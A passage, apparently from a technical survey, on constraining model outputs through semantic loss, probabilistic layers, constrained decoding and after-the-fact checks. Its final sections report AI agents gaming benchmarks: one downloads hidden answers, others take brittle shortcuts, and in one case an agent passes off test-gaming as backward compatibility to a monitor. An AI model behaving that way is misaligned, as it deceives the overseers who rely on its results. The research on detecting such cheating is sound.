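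Computing the loss requires the rule but not the right answer, so a network can learn from unlabeled examples. With 100 labeled images of handwritten digits, the rule "exactly one digit" raised a simple network's accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 percent, but the rule made almost no difference when all the images were labeled.

Semantic loss is still a form of policing, because it penalizes invalid outputs during training but doesn't block them afterward. It can also push a network that treats its labels as independent toward certainty that the evidence doesn't support. Suppose such a network is sure that an animal is not a rabbit and evenly split between cat and dog. It then assigns a probability of 0.25 each to "both" and "neither". Under the rule that exactly one label must be true, the loss is 0.69, and the network can bring it to zero only by becoming certain of a single label. Conditioning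 on the rule would give "cat" and "dog" 0.5 each, which is what the network's evidence supports.

### Semantic probabilistic layers guarantee it

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, built conditioning into the network itself. Their layer replaces the network's last layer and gives output *y* for input *x* the probability

*p(y | x)* = *q(y | x)* · *c(x, y)* / *Z(x)*.

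Here *q* is a learned probabilistic circuit whose parameters come from the rest of the network, and *c* is the compiled constraint, which equals 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones. *Z(x)* is the sum of *q · c* over all outputs. For the shelter photo, *Z* is 0.428, and the layer's output is the last column of the table above.

To compute *Z*, the layer multiplies the two circuits together. This is easy when they are *compatible*, meaning they split the variables in the same way. If both circuits multiply a part about cats by a part about dogs and rabbits, the layer can multiply the two cat parts together, do the same with the other two parts, and get another decomposable product. Ahmed and colleagues prove that, for smooth, decomposable and compatible circuits, the whole calculation takes time proportional to the product of the circuits' sizes. If the circuits are also deterministic,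 finding the most likely valid output takes no longer.

The learned circuit can also represent correlations between labels. This adds little under the exactly-one rule, because independent probabilities plus conditioning can already produce any split between cat, dog and rabbit that leaves each some chance. It matters more for routes on a map. Suppose two routes cross halfway, so that switching at the crossing produces two hybrid routes. If each road segment has an independent probability, the product of the two hybrids' probabilities must equal the product of the two originals'. The network therefore can't give each original route a probability of one half, which would leave zero for the hybrids. A mixture of several independent models can represent this split, and it is compatible with any constraint circuit.

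Because *Z* is exact, the network can train directly on the conditioned probability of the right answer. If the animal is a cat, the loss is −log 0.505, or 0.68, which equals the ordinary loss for "cat only" (1.53) minus the semantic loss (0.85). Training through the layer therefore removes exactly the pressure toward validity that semantic loss adds. The network no longer has to learn the rule, but its raw outputs may break it as often as before, so the layer has to stay in place.

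A low *Z* is also worth recording because it can reveal a problem that the conditioned probabilities alone don't. If the network gave both "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.99, the conditioned answer would be close to 50-50, as it was for the evenly split network. But *Z* would be under 0.02, a sign that the network had badly misjudged the photo or that the photo showed two animals.

Ahmed and colleagues also describe a single-circuit version, which puts learned weights directly on the sums in the constraint circuit and makes the weights at each sum add up to 1. For the shelter photo, the top sum would give "cat" a weight of 0.505 and the other branch 0.495, and that branch would give "dog" 0.83 and "rabbit" 0.17. No path through the circuit leads to an invalid output, so there is nothing to renormalize. This is restriction in the full sense, because the network learns a distribution over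 valid outputs only.

### Results from 2022

Ahmed and colleagues tested the layers on four kinds of task. In the first, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a 4×4 grid with a third of its edges missing. In the second, it had to predict how a person would rank four types of sushi from their ranking of six others. The third used 12×12 terrain maps from the video game Warcraft II, on which the network had to find the cheapest route between opposite corners. The researchers compared the layers with the same network without constraints, with semantic loss, and with an extension of semantic loss that also rewards confidence among the valid outputs (Ahmed, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization*).

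| 2022 results, percent exactly right / percent valid | Grid paths | Sushi rankings | Warcraft routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 5.6 / 7.0 | 1.0 / 2.7 | 55.0 / 56.9 |
| Semantic loss | 28.5 / 75.2 | 15.0 / 69.8 | 59.4 / 61.2 |
| Semantic loss plus entropy term | 30.1 / 91.6 | 18.2 / 96.0 | not reported |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 37.6 / 100 | 20.8 / 100 | 78.2 / 100 |

The construction guarantees the 100s, so the experiments mainly provide evidence about the other number in each cell. The gain is large on Warcraft. On the other two tasks, the layer has a modest lead over the entropy method, about 24 of 320 test grids and 26 of 1,000 people. The layer got slightly fewer individual labels right on Warcraft, 96.3 percent against 97.7. An unconstrained network can score well on that measure with a route that is almost entirely correct but has a gap in the middle.

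The fourth task covered 12 datasets in which labels form a hierarchy, so that anything labeled "cat", for example, must also be labeled "animal". The main competitor also guaranteed valid outputs. The layer got more answers exactly right on 11 of the 12 datasets and about as many on the other. On a dataset of microscopic algae, it raised the share of exactly right answers from 48.2 to 58.7 percent. Since both methods always produced valid outputs, the difference must come from something else, plausibly the layer's ability to represent correlations.

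Validity is a much weaker property than correctness, though. On the grid task every path was valid and 62 percent of them were wrong.

### What has followed

Researchers have since applied the layers to more kinds of rules. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (2026) compiles ontologies, formal descriptions of a field's concepts and how they relate, into circuits and uses them with both semantic loss and the layers. *CircuitSynth* (2026) samples a logically valid plan from a compiled circuit and has a language model turn it into text. The guarantee covers only the plan, so the text could still depart from it. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) still treats semantic probabilistic layers as representative of the state of the art, and notes that someone has to supply the constraint as a well-formed logical formula.

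Size remains the main obstacle. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* reports that no exact compiler can yet handle the rules of 9×9 Sudoku. A common shortcut is to treat the parts of a constraint as independent. For the shelter photo, this means multiplying the probability that at least one label is true by the probability, for each pair of labels, that they are not both true. The result is 0.449 instead of 0.428. The error is small here but can be arbitrarily large. *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2023) starts from this shortcut and then restores the dependencies that matter most, measured by how much information one part of the constraint carries about another.

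Such estimates are useful for training, but they can weaken the guarantee. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* also studies compressed circuits that are only approximately 1 on valid outputs and 0 on invalid ones. A layer built on such a circuit could be unsound, leaving some probability on invalid outputs.

*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) keeps the guarantee of a valid result but gives up conditioning. It goes through the outputs in a fixed order and gives each one its most likely value among those that still allow a valid result. Starting with "cat", it would label the shelter photo a cat. But in the order rabbit, dog, cat, it would reject "rabbit", accept "dog" at 0.55 and then have to reject "cat", even though "cat" is the most likely valid answer.

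In exchange, the method handles larger problems. On 30×30 Warcraft maps, all of its routes were valid, compared with 6.4 percent for the unconstrained network. Only 12.1 percent were optimal, up from 5.1 percent. Semantic probabilistic layers exceeded the five-second limit per training example, even on the 12×12 maps that Ahmed and colleagues had used in 2022. The comparison encoded the constraint by tracking a walk step by step, so the encoding may have contributed to the timeout as much as the layers did.

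One of Konathala and colleagues' ablations supports the argument for conditioning. On the 12×12 maps, an ordinary trained network found the minimum-cost route 59.7 percent of the time. Adding their constraint step to a trained network, without retraining, raised this to 78.3 percent, and training with the step gave 78.7 percent. Nearly all of the benefit came from removing invalid outputs from a network whose predictions were already useful. When they trained a network with the step and then removed it, the network did no better than the ordinary one.

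### From yes/no outputs to positions on a map

Many safety rules concern continuous quantities, such as where a vehicle may drive. Conditioning on such a rule requires an integral over the permitted region instead of a sum. Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* that such constraints have no known circuit representation with the structural properties that make the sum tractable. Their *probabilistic algebraic layer* (PAL) uses polynomials instead.

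PAL accepts any combination of linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not", so the permitted region can have holes and separate pieces. Suppose a robot's position *y* lies between −1 and 1, and an obstacle covers the stretch from −0.5 to 0.5. Let the unnormalized density be zero inside the obstacle and *a* + *b*·*y*² elsewhere, where the network computes non-negative *a* and *b* from the input. Over the permitted region, the integral of 1 is 1 and the integral of *y*² is about 0.583, so the normalizer is about *a* + 0.583*b*. The two integrals depend on the permitted region, not on the input, so PAL computes them once. For an input that gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the normalizer is 2.75.

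For a real map, PAL breaks the permitted region into convex pieces, cuts those into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and integrates each term of the polynomial exactly over each piece. Squaring the polynomials keeps the density from going negative. In the PAL paper, the largest polynomial used on a complicated campus map took 17 seconds to integrate.

PAL was tested on aerial footage of pedestrians, cyclists and cars at Stanford University, with the areas where nobody could walk marked by hand. Given five points along a path, a network had to predict where the person or vehicle would go next. One baseline used a mixture of Gaussians (bell curves) with no knowledge of the obstacles. The other, DeepSeaProbLog, trains a network to put as much probability as possible in the permitted area, much like semantic loss. Higher log-likelihoods are better.

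| | Scene 1: log-likelihood | Scene 1: in forbidden areas | Scene 2: log-likelihood | Scene 2: in forbidden areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, 10 knots | −2.08 | 0% | −2.23 | 0% |
| PAL, 14 knots | −2.27 | 0% | −2.09 | 0% |
| Mixture of 50 Gaussians | −2.64 | 21% | −2.39 | 15% |
| Mixture of 100 Gaussians | −2.83 | 20% | −2.42 | 14% |
| DeepSeaProbLog | −3.87 | 49% | −3.61 | 36% |

(Knots are the points where the pieces of PAL's polynomials meet.)

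Part of PAL's lead in likelihood comes from conditioning. If a mixture puts 15 percent of its probability on forbidden areas, cutting those areas out after training and rescaling the rest would raise its log-likelihood by roughly 0.16. In the second scene, that would bring the better mixture to about −2.23, level with the smaller PAL. In the first scene it would reach only about −2.40, so more of PAL's lead there comes from its other advantages. DeepSeaProbLog's figures describe its distribution before it rejects invalid samples, and it had to fit everything with a single Gaussian.

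The baselines put less than 2 percent of their probability in forbidden areas when modeling where people go in general, rather than how a particular path continues. They put much more there when making individual predictions, where they had less data to learn from. Supplying the constraint should help most in such cases.

PAL can also compute the exact probability of hitting an obstacle that has just appeared, given the constraints already in force. Its main limits are that the inequalities must be linear and that the computation required grows quickly with the number of output dimensions, which was two for the campus predictions.

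### How far the likeness to safe programs goes

Karwowski and colleagues write that the rules of their safe statistical language "seem analogous" to decomposability and smoothness. They don't prove a formal connection, and the analogy is closer for one property than for the other.

The smoothness requirement closely parallels the rule that both branches of a safe program must observe the same data points. Violating either causes the same kind of miscount.

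Decomposability is a looser match. Two successive parts of a safe program can't observe the same data point, but the second part may use a data point that the first has already observed. In the earlier example of two flips that match 90 percent of the time, both factors depend on the first flip, so their product isn't decomposable. A circuit for the same distribution needs a separate branch for each value of the first flip. A coin needs only two branches, but a temperature reading would need infinitely many.

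The safe language has no equivalent of determinism, so a program can choose at random between overlapping explanations of the same data. Learned probabilistic circuits also allow this.

The two sets of rules also serve different purposes. The circuit properties make a total quick to compute. The language rules fix the total over all possible datasets at 1 without anyone computing it, but the likelihood of one particular dataset may still be hard to calculate, and Karwowski and colleagues had to estimate it by simulation. A constraint circuit with a total of 0.428 is usable because the layer divides by that number, whereas a statistical program with the same total would count as a likelihood hack.

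## Restricting a language model token by token

A semantic probabilistic layer can divide by the total probability of the valid outputs because its circuits make that total easy to compute. For a large language model, the total is usually impractical to compute because there are far too many possible texts to add up. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so constrained decoding enforces the rule at every token instead. This can distort the relative probabilities of valid texts.

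### How constrained decoding works

Suppose a program expects a language model to reply in JSON, a standard format for structured data, with an object of the form `{"x": 12}`, where the number can be any integer. A *finite automaton* can describe every acceptable reply. It consists of a few states joined by arrows, each labeled with the tokens that lead from one state to the next. A reply is valid if its tokens lead from the starting state to an accepting one.

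To write each token, the decoder goes through four steps:

1. It follows the arrows for the text so far to find the automaton's current state.
2. It finds every token that keeps the text *completable*, meaning that some continuation would still make it valid.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. This is the *mask*.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and samples from them.

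Suppose the text so far is `{"x": 1`, and the model gives a probability of 0.5 to the digit 2, 0.3 to the closing brace and 0.2 to a comma. A comma would begin a second field, which the format doesn't allow, so masking removes it, and the probabilities of the digit and the brace rise to 0.625 and 0.375.

A finite automaton stores only its current state, so it can't match brackets nested to any depth. Programming languages need *context-free grammars*, and a decoder for one keeps a stack of the structures it still has to close. Tokens complicate this further because a single token can contain the end of one grammatical unit and the start of the next. Open-source tools such as Outlines and XGrammar handle these details, and OpenAI and Anthropic offer constrained decoding to their customers.

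In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove that any text that ends normally under the mask satisfies the grammar. They also prove that two grammars for the same language produce identical masks, so a designer can replace a slow grammar with a faster one without changing what the model writes.

However, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that a decoder can keep allowing opening braces, because a longer text could always close them. If the token limit then cuts the text off before they are closed, the output is invalid.

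### One valid string in 17, half of the time

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distortion with a model that writes five random bits, with all 32 possible strings equally likely. The rule allows 00000 and any string that starts with 1, for a total of 17 strings. Conditioning the model on the rule should make those 17 equally likely.

| | 00000 | Each of the 16 strings starting with 1 |
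|---|---|---|
| Model with no rule | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| Model conditioned on the rule | 1/17 | 1/17 |
| Model with a mask | 1/2 | 1/32 |

At the first bit, the mask blocks nothing, since both 0 and 1 can lead to a valid string. The model writes 0 half the time. After a 0, the mask blocks every 1, so the other four bits have to be zeros. Without the mask, the model would have written those four zeros only one time in 16. Renormalizing raises the probability of each of them from 1/2 to 1, so the new probabilities don't reflect how unlikely the path was.

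Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the general formula. Let *α*ₜ be the *valid mass* at step *t*, the total probability that the model gives to the tokens the mask allows. If the unmasked model gives a valid text *y* the probability *p(y)*, the masked model gives it

*p(y)* / (*α*₁ · *α*₂ · … · *α*ₙ).

For 00000, the valid masses are 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, so masking raises its probability from 1/32 to 1/2. For the other strings, the valid masses are all 1. True conditioning would divide the probability of every valid text by the same number, 17/32. Masking divides each text's probability by the product of its own valid masses, so it favors texts that pass through steps where the model gave little probability to valid tokens.

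Masking can also distort a model's choices in code. In an example from *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025), a model completes a call to PyTorch, a machine-learning library, to compute the rank of a matrix. Without masking, it gives 57 percent probability to `matrix_rank`, which the installed version no longer includes, 19 percent to the replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2 percent to `matrix_power`, which does something else. With masking, `matrix_power` becomes the most likely completion, at 58 percent. Some valid names start with `matrix`, so the mask lets the model begin that way and blocks `rank` only afterward. The replacement goes from being 96 times as likely as `matrix_power` to about a third as likely.

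### Weighting each token by the chance of a valid ending

The exact correction requires one more quantity. Let *h* be the probability that the unmasked model, continuing from a given point, would end up with a valid text. The conditioned model then gives the next token *v* the probability

*p(v | text so far)* · *h(text so far + v)* / *h(text so far)*.

In the five-bit example, *h* is 1/16 after a first bit of 0 and 1 after a first bit of 1. The weights for the first bit are therefore 1/2 · 1/16 and 1/2 · 1. Their ratio is 1 to 16, so 0 gets its correct probability of 1/17, and the later bits need no correction.

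An ordinary mask checks only whether a valid ending exists. Alpay and Senturk prove that masking agrees with conditioning at a given step exactly when *h* is the same for every allowed token. They also show that the divergence at that step is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest *h* to the smallest. For the first bit, that limit is log 16, or 2.8 nats, and the actual divergence is 0.75.

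Reddy and colleagues instead measure how far the masked distribution diverges from the unmasked one, which is log(1/*α*ₜ) at each step, and add this up over the whole text. In the five-bit example the sum averages 1.39 nats. But even perfect conditioning diverges from the unmasked model by log(32/17), or 0.63 nats, because it has to drop the invalid strings, so only the remaining 0.75 is distortion. A step with a tiny valid mass *α*ₜ may cause no distortion at all. If every valid reply has to start with an opening brace, forcing the brace leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

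### Running several texts in parallel

Since *h* is intractable for most language models and grammars, practical fixes estimate it or avoid computing it. *Sequential Monte Carlo* generates several texts, called particles, at once. The algorithm adds a token to each particle under the mask and multiplies the particle's weight by the valid mass at that step. It then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so texts that relied on improbable tokens tend to disappear and the others tend to be copied.

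In the five-bit example, a particle that starts with 0 loses half of its weight at each of the next four steps, which leaves it with the correct final weight of 1/16. This correction works only if there are other particles to choose from. A simplified version that redraws once, at the end, would produce 00000 half of the time with one particle, 28 percent with two, 13 percent with four and 8 percent with eight, compared with the correct figure of 6 percent.

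*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) compared masking with five-particle sequential Monte Carlo on five tasks, using Llama models with 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Score with masking | Score with five particles | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries in SQL | 0.57 | 0.61 | 5.0× |
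| JSON documents | 0.78 | 0.90 | 2.8× |
| Inferring an agent's goal | 0.18 | 0.53 | 3.4× |
| Drug-like molecules | 0.57 | 0.57 | 2.6× |
| Matching text patterns | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.8× |

On the two tasks with no improvement, the mask allowed a token only if a valid completion existed. On the other three, the check was looser and could allow a token that left no valid completion. The JSON score records only whether the document was valid, so the gain there can't come from restoring the model's preferences among valid documents. These results mostly show that extra particles can compensate for an imperfect mask.

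*AdapTrack* goes back and changes earlier tokens. When the mask blocks `rank` in the PyTorch example, the algorithm recalculates the probability of having started with `matrix`, which falls from 60 percent to 0.55 percent. It then almost always returns to `matrix` and picks a different token.

Li and colleagues tested this on 419 functions from TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, whose names gained a prefix in a later version. Qwen2.5 Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, produced the right new name 7 percent of the time without a constraint, 18 percent with masking and 55 percent with backtracking. They designed that test to trigger the problem. On 1,000 real files from GitHub, the figures were 22, 36 and 49 percent. Backtracking adds no information about which function is right, so distortion had hidden quite a lot of what the model could do.

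### A length budget and a hidden Markov model

Dang and colleagues first address texts that never finish. Their decoder works backward from the automaton's accepting states and records which states can reach an ending in one token, in two, and so on up to the token limit. While the model writes, the mask also blocks any token that would leave too few tokens to finish, so every text is valid when it reaches the limit. For instance, with three braces open and three tokens left, the model has to start closing them.

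This doesn't help in the five-bit example, because every text the mask allows there already finishes on time. To reduce distortion, the researchers add an estimate of *h* from a *hidden Markov model*, a much simpler text generator. It moves at random between hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the next token. What it writes next depends only on its current hidden state, so a short calculation can add up the probabilities of all its continuations.

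The researchers train the hidden Markov model to imitate the language model, using 2 million sampled texts. They then multiply the trained model with the automaton by pairing each hidden state with each arrow of the automaton. Paths that break the rule get a probability of zero, and the total over the remaining paths is the chance of a valid ending. Semantic probabilistic layers multiply two circuits in the same way. As with those layers, the calculation is exact, but here it is exact for the hidden Markov model and not for the language model it imitates. The decoder blends the result with the language model's probabilities and uses sequential Monte Carlo to correct the remaining error.

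Zhang and colleagues' Ctrl-G had already combined a hidden Markov model with an automaton in 2024. It required a *deterministic* automaton, in which each token leads from a state to exactly one next state. Such automata can be huge. Suppose a function takes parameters x1 to xn and y1 to yn, and a call must include at least one matching pair. A deterministic automaton needs a separate state for every combination of x's seen so far, so its size grows exponentially with *n*. A nondeterministic automaton can follow several paths at once, each checking for a single pair, so its size grows only linearly.

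For the SQL grammar that Dang and colleagues used, the nondeterministic automaton has 7,999 states when it reads single characters, while the deterministic one has 57,263. When reading whole tokens, the nondeterministic automaton has 31,858 states, and the computer ran out of memory building the deterministic one. However, a nondeterministic automaton counts a text twice if it has two accepting paths, the same error that determinism prevents in circuits. The particle weights correct for this error too.

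### All calls valid, about 70 percent correct

The main test was function calling. Llama 3.1 8B received a question and a set of functions, and had to write a call with the right function and arguments in at most 128 tokens. In a second test, the model turned questions into SQL queries, which counted as correct if they returned the right data.

| | Ordinary mask | Length-budget mask | Length budget plus hidden Markov model |
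|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON calls, 16 particles | 95.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid Python-style calls, 16 particles | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct SQL, 1 particle | 59.8% | 59.0% | 56.2% |
| Correct SQL, 4 particles | 65.4% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| Correct SQL, 8 particles | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.1% |
| Time per token, relative to no constraint | 1.08× | 1.10× | 3.11× to 10.2× |

The length budget is worth the small delay, since it raises the share of valid JSON calls from 95.4 to 100 percent and adds about 2 percent to the time per token. The hidden Markov model is harder to justify. It makes each token take at least three times as long, and up to ten times as long with the largest version. With eight particles it raised SQL accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, and with one particle it lowered accuracy. There were only 500 SQL questions, so even the lead of almost two percentage points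 over the ordinary mask amounts to about ten queries.

As with the grid paths from semantic probabilistic layers, many of the valid calls were wrong. With 16 particles, the ordinary mask produced correct JSON calls 69.7 percent of the time, and the best of the new methods did so 71.6 percent of the time. More than a quarter of the best method's calls were valid but wrong. Its gain over the ordinary mask was 4.6 points in valid calls but only 1.9 in correct ones. Going from 8 to 16 particles raised accuracy by just 0.1 points, so better conditioning probably can't fix many of the remaining errors, which come from the model itself.

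Özgü and colleagues estimate *h* with much less computation. They train a logistic regression, a very simple statistical model, to predict whether the finished text will be valid. Its inputs are the candidate token, the decoder's position in the grammar and any half-written word, and the decoder already tracks the last two. It needs 1,000 unmasked samples for each grammar and a few minutes of training.

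They tested it with Mistral 7B on 14 grammars for formulas that manipulate bits. The average divergence from the conditioned model fell from about 0.16 to 0.04 nats, with improvements on 12 of the 14. The divergence covers only the valid texts that appeared in 1,000 samples. Generation was slightly faster than with plain masking, perhaps because the model took fewer long detours. The evidence on SQL is thin, with improvements on three of four queries. The correction only reweights tokens the mask already allows, so a poor estimate can make the text worse but not invalid.

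### Drafting first

Even perfect conditioning doesn't help if the conditioned model is bad at the task. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and reply with a JSON object containing only the answer. With masking, it gave the intermediate value 2*x* − 1 = 27 instead of the correct answer, *x* = 14.

Reddy and colleagues blame the low valid mass of the tokens that the format forces on the model. But those tokens are the same whatever the answer is, so they can't distort the choice between 27 and 14, and exact conditioning would give much the same result. A simpler explanation is that the format left the model no room to work through the problem before answering.

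The paper's remedy, *draft-conditioned constrained decoding*, fits that explanation. The model first writes an unconstrained draft, then writes the final answer under the mask with the draft in its context. In the example, 14 then gets almost all of the probability. Across six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and four sets of math and logic problems, the share of answers that were both valid and correct rose from 32.9 to 43.5 percent. On grade-school math, the smallest model went from 15 to 39 percent and the largest from 86 to 95. The largest model scored 91 percent when asked for JSON without a mask, which was better than its score with a mask and no draft.

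On grade-school math, a single answer with a draft was right 78 percent of the time, averaged over the models, while a majority vote among 13 masked answers was right 73 percent, so more tries alone don't explain the gain from drafting.

Reddy and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the mask from that of the prompt. On harder math problems, the largest model got 76 percent right with a plain prompt, 71 percent when the prompt described the JSON format, and 48 percent when they added the mask. They conclude that masking causes most of the loss. However, the mask also stops the model from writing out its working, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the loss comes from distortion and how much from lack of space. A reasoning model that works through a problem before it replies should avoid much of the loss, as long as the mask applies only to the final answer. The guarantee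 then covers only that answer, and the reasoning before it can contain anything.

### Training with the grammar in the loop

Training can also adapt a model to its mask. In *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026), the model writes three texts for each input under the grammar, and a search for high-probability texts adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model scores each text by how likely it is given the input and by how well the copy can reconstruct the input from it. The copy scores without the mask, because renormalizing over the allowed tokens would hide how improbable some of them were. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring texts more likely.

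This is restriction rather than conditioning. Tuccio and colleagues tested it on translating English into written sign-language glosses, classifying scientific abstracts and extracting names, using Llama models of three sizes. Scores rose by an average of 9.8 points compared with always taking the most likely allowed token. The method needs no extra computation after training, but each new grammar requires new training. On extracting names, the original model with beam search, which keeps several promising texts at each step, still did better.

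The two scores worked much less reliably on their own. Training the largest model only on reconstructing the input lowered its name-extraction performance from 75 to 60, and training the smallest only on likelihood lowered its classification performance from 38 to 29. The researchers found that each score favored its own shortcut. Likelihood, for example, favored uninformative text. Although every candidate satisfied the grammar, the optimizer still found some that scored well but did the job badly.

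### From syntax to types and runtime errors

A context-free grammar can require matching brackets, but it can't ensure that a variable exists or that a program never adds a number to a truth value. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, enforce such rules while the model writes. They split a programming language into many small grammars, such as one for expressions that produce text, and fill in the names available at each point in the program. After `local b: boolean =`, for instance, the model can only write an expression that evaluates to true or false, using only variables and functions that exist. When the code could continue in several ways, the system runs a parser for each and drops the parsers that the next piece of code rules out.

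To make this practical, the researchers, who work at Netflix, designed sLua, a version of the scripting language Lua in which a program must state a variable's type before its value. The parser therefore always has the type before it reaches the expression. To rule out runtime errors as well, they removed null pointers, recursive functions and data structures that can grow, and they limited how long loops can run. The model uses sLua to write new abilities for characters in a dungeon game, and its scripts can call 55 functions that act on the game world. The researchers prove that every script the model finishes will run to its end without an error. Like the safe statistical language, sLua excludes some constructs so that a theorem can cover every program.

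The researchers ran eight prompts ten times each with Qwen2.5 Coder 32B. Constrained decoding had the highest success rate of the methods tested. It failed only when masking led the model to repeat itself until it reached the 1,500-token limit without finishing. A length budget would force the model to finish, but Dang and colleagues' version needs a finite automaton, and one that tracked every variable and type would be enormous.

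The theorem doesn't cover the quality of the abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the scripts and gave at least 90 out of 100 to 33 of the 80 constrained scripts and 38 of the 80 it had written itself without a constraint, though it may have favored its own work. Both methods allowed failed scripts to be corrected. Constrained generation ran at 7.6 tokens per second, compared with 18.9 without the constraint.

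Also in 2025, Niels Mündler and colleagues introduced type-constrained decoding for TypeScript, a typed language. *AdapTrack* applies the group's type checker to two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The table shows how often each model's first attempt passed the tests.

| | No constraint | Type mask | Type mask with backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, HumanEval | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% |
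| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, HumanEval | 44.7% | 47.2% | 49.7% |
| StarCoder2 7B, HumanEval | 37.7% | 37.1% | 37.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B, HumanEval | 34.0% | 34.6% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, MBPP | 66.9% | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, MBPP | 36.4% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| StarCoder2 7B, MBPP | 56.7% | 52.1% | 54.4% |
| CodeLlama 7B, MBPP | 48.7% | 45.9% | 47.7% |

The type mask worsened results in five of the eight comparisons. Backtracking improved on the mask in all eight, so distortion affects whole programs as well as single function names. In the best result, 29 percent of the programs still failed their tests.

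However, distortion can't explain why the mask sometimes does worse than no constraint. In these runs the model always took the most likely token. If it writes a working program without the mask, a correct type checker should allow every token, and masking should change nothing. The researchers therefore attribute the losses to limitations of the checker, which must sometimes block a working program or fail to finish in time.

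## The case for checking afterward

A type checker that runs while a model writes has to check unfinished programs. A check afterward can run the finished program, and it doesn't interfere with how the model writes. The simplest such method is *rejection sampling*, in which the model generates complete outputs until one passes the check.

### Generating until something passes

Rejection sampling avoids the distortion that masks introduce. Take the model that writes five random bits, where 17 of the 32 strings are valid. Each try produces 00000 with probability 1/32 and fails with probability 15/32, in which case the model starts again. The chance that the first valid string is 00000 is therefore

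1/32 · (1 + 15/32 + (15/32)² + …) = 1/32 · 32/17 = 1/17.

This is exactly what conditioning requires, whereas the mask gave 00000 a probability of 1/2. The same sum gives *p(y)/Z* for any valid output *y* of any model. Checking afterward doesn't require anyone to compute *Z*, compile a circuit or estimate the chance of a valid ending. The check only has to determine whether an output is valid, so a chemist can discard a model's invalid molecules without knowing how the model works.

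Checking afterward requires extra tries. If a fraction *Z* of the outputs is valid, getting a valid one takes 1/*Z* tries on average. That is 1.9 for the five bits and about 14 for the unconstrained network whose grid paths were valid 7 percent of the time. Long outputs can require many more. If a text has 200 steps and each has a 97 percent chance of keeping it valid, only about one text in 440 ends up valid. Abandoning a text as soon as it can no longer become valid saves time without changing the result.

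### Checks that look beyond the output

Some cheating leaves no trace in the output. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to work out which records in a telecom dataset referred to the same entity. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. The submission passed all ten tests. In another run, an agent earned the same reward by analyzing the data as intended. A rule about the format or accuracy of the submitted file can't distinguish the two runs, but a record of what each agent downloaded can.

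Blocking the network would close that route, but others would remain. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) audited three open-weight coding agents on 300 software tasks. One shortcut it looked for was writing out a fix the model remembered from its training data. The remembered fix may be exactly the code a programmer would want, so a restriction on the output can't exclude it. When the researchers cut off the network, fewer shortcuts succeeded, but agents still attempted them in 59 to 91 percent of runs, compared with 61 to 90 percent before.

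Sometimes it takes an expert to judge whether a trick is acceptable. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents attempting a contest to train a small language model to a target quality as fast as possible. Some froze part of the model or stopped training the moment they reached the target. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, needed the contest's human maintainer to separate these brittle gains from legitimate optimization.

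Checks are also easy to revise. In Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan's *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, an inspection agent reads the logs, commit history and file changes after each run for signs of cheating, such as altered evaluation code or suspiciously perfect results. During development, the researchers planted known hacks and refined the agent's instructions in response. BenchShield saves the evidence from each run, so an improved checker can relabel old runs without repeating them. Adding a rule to a restricted language, by contrast, can require a new proof and a retrained model.

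Neither of these checks rules out an approach in advance. This is an advantage in research, where the best method may be one that nobody thought to put in the language.

### How much cheating monitors catch

Measuring a cheating detector's accuracy requires known cases of cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) produced them in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests of existing coding problems to contradict the written task, for instance by changing an expected result from 2 to 3. They told the agents to follow the written task, so any agent that passed the altered tests must have violated that instruction.

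Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, then read the transcripts. They caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on self-contained problems. On repairs to large software projects, Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 percent and Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 percent. In one missed case, the task was to stop using an outdated database setting, but the altered test required that setting to take priority. The agent described complying with the test as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted this explanation.

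Several tests from 2026 used other kinds of material:

- Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined public datasets of cheating and honest responses and tested six models on 5,021 of them.
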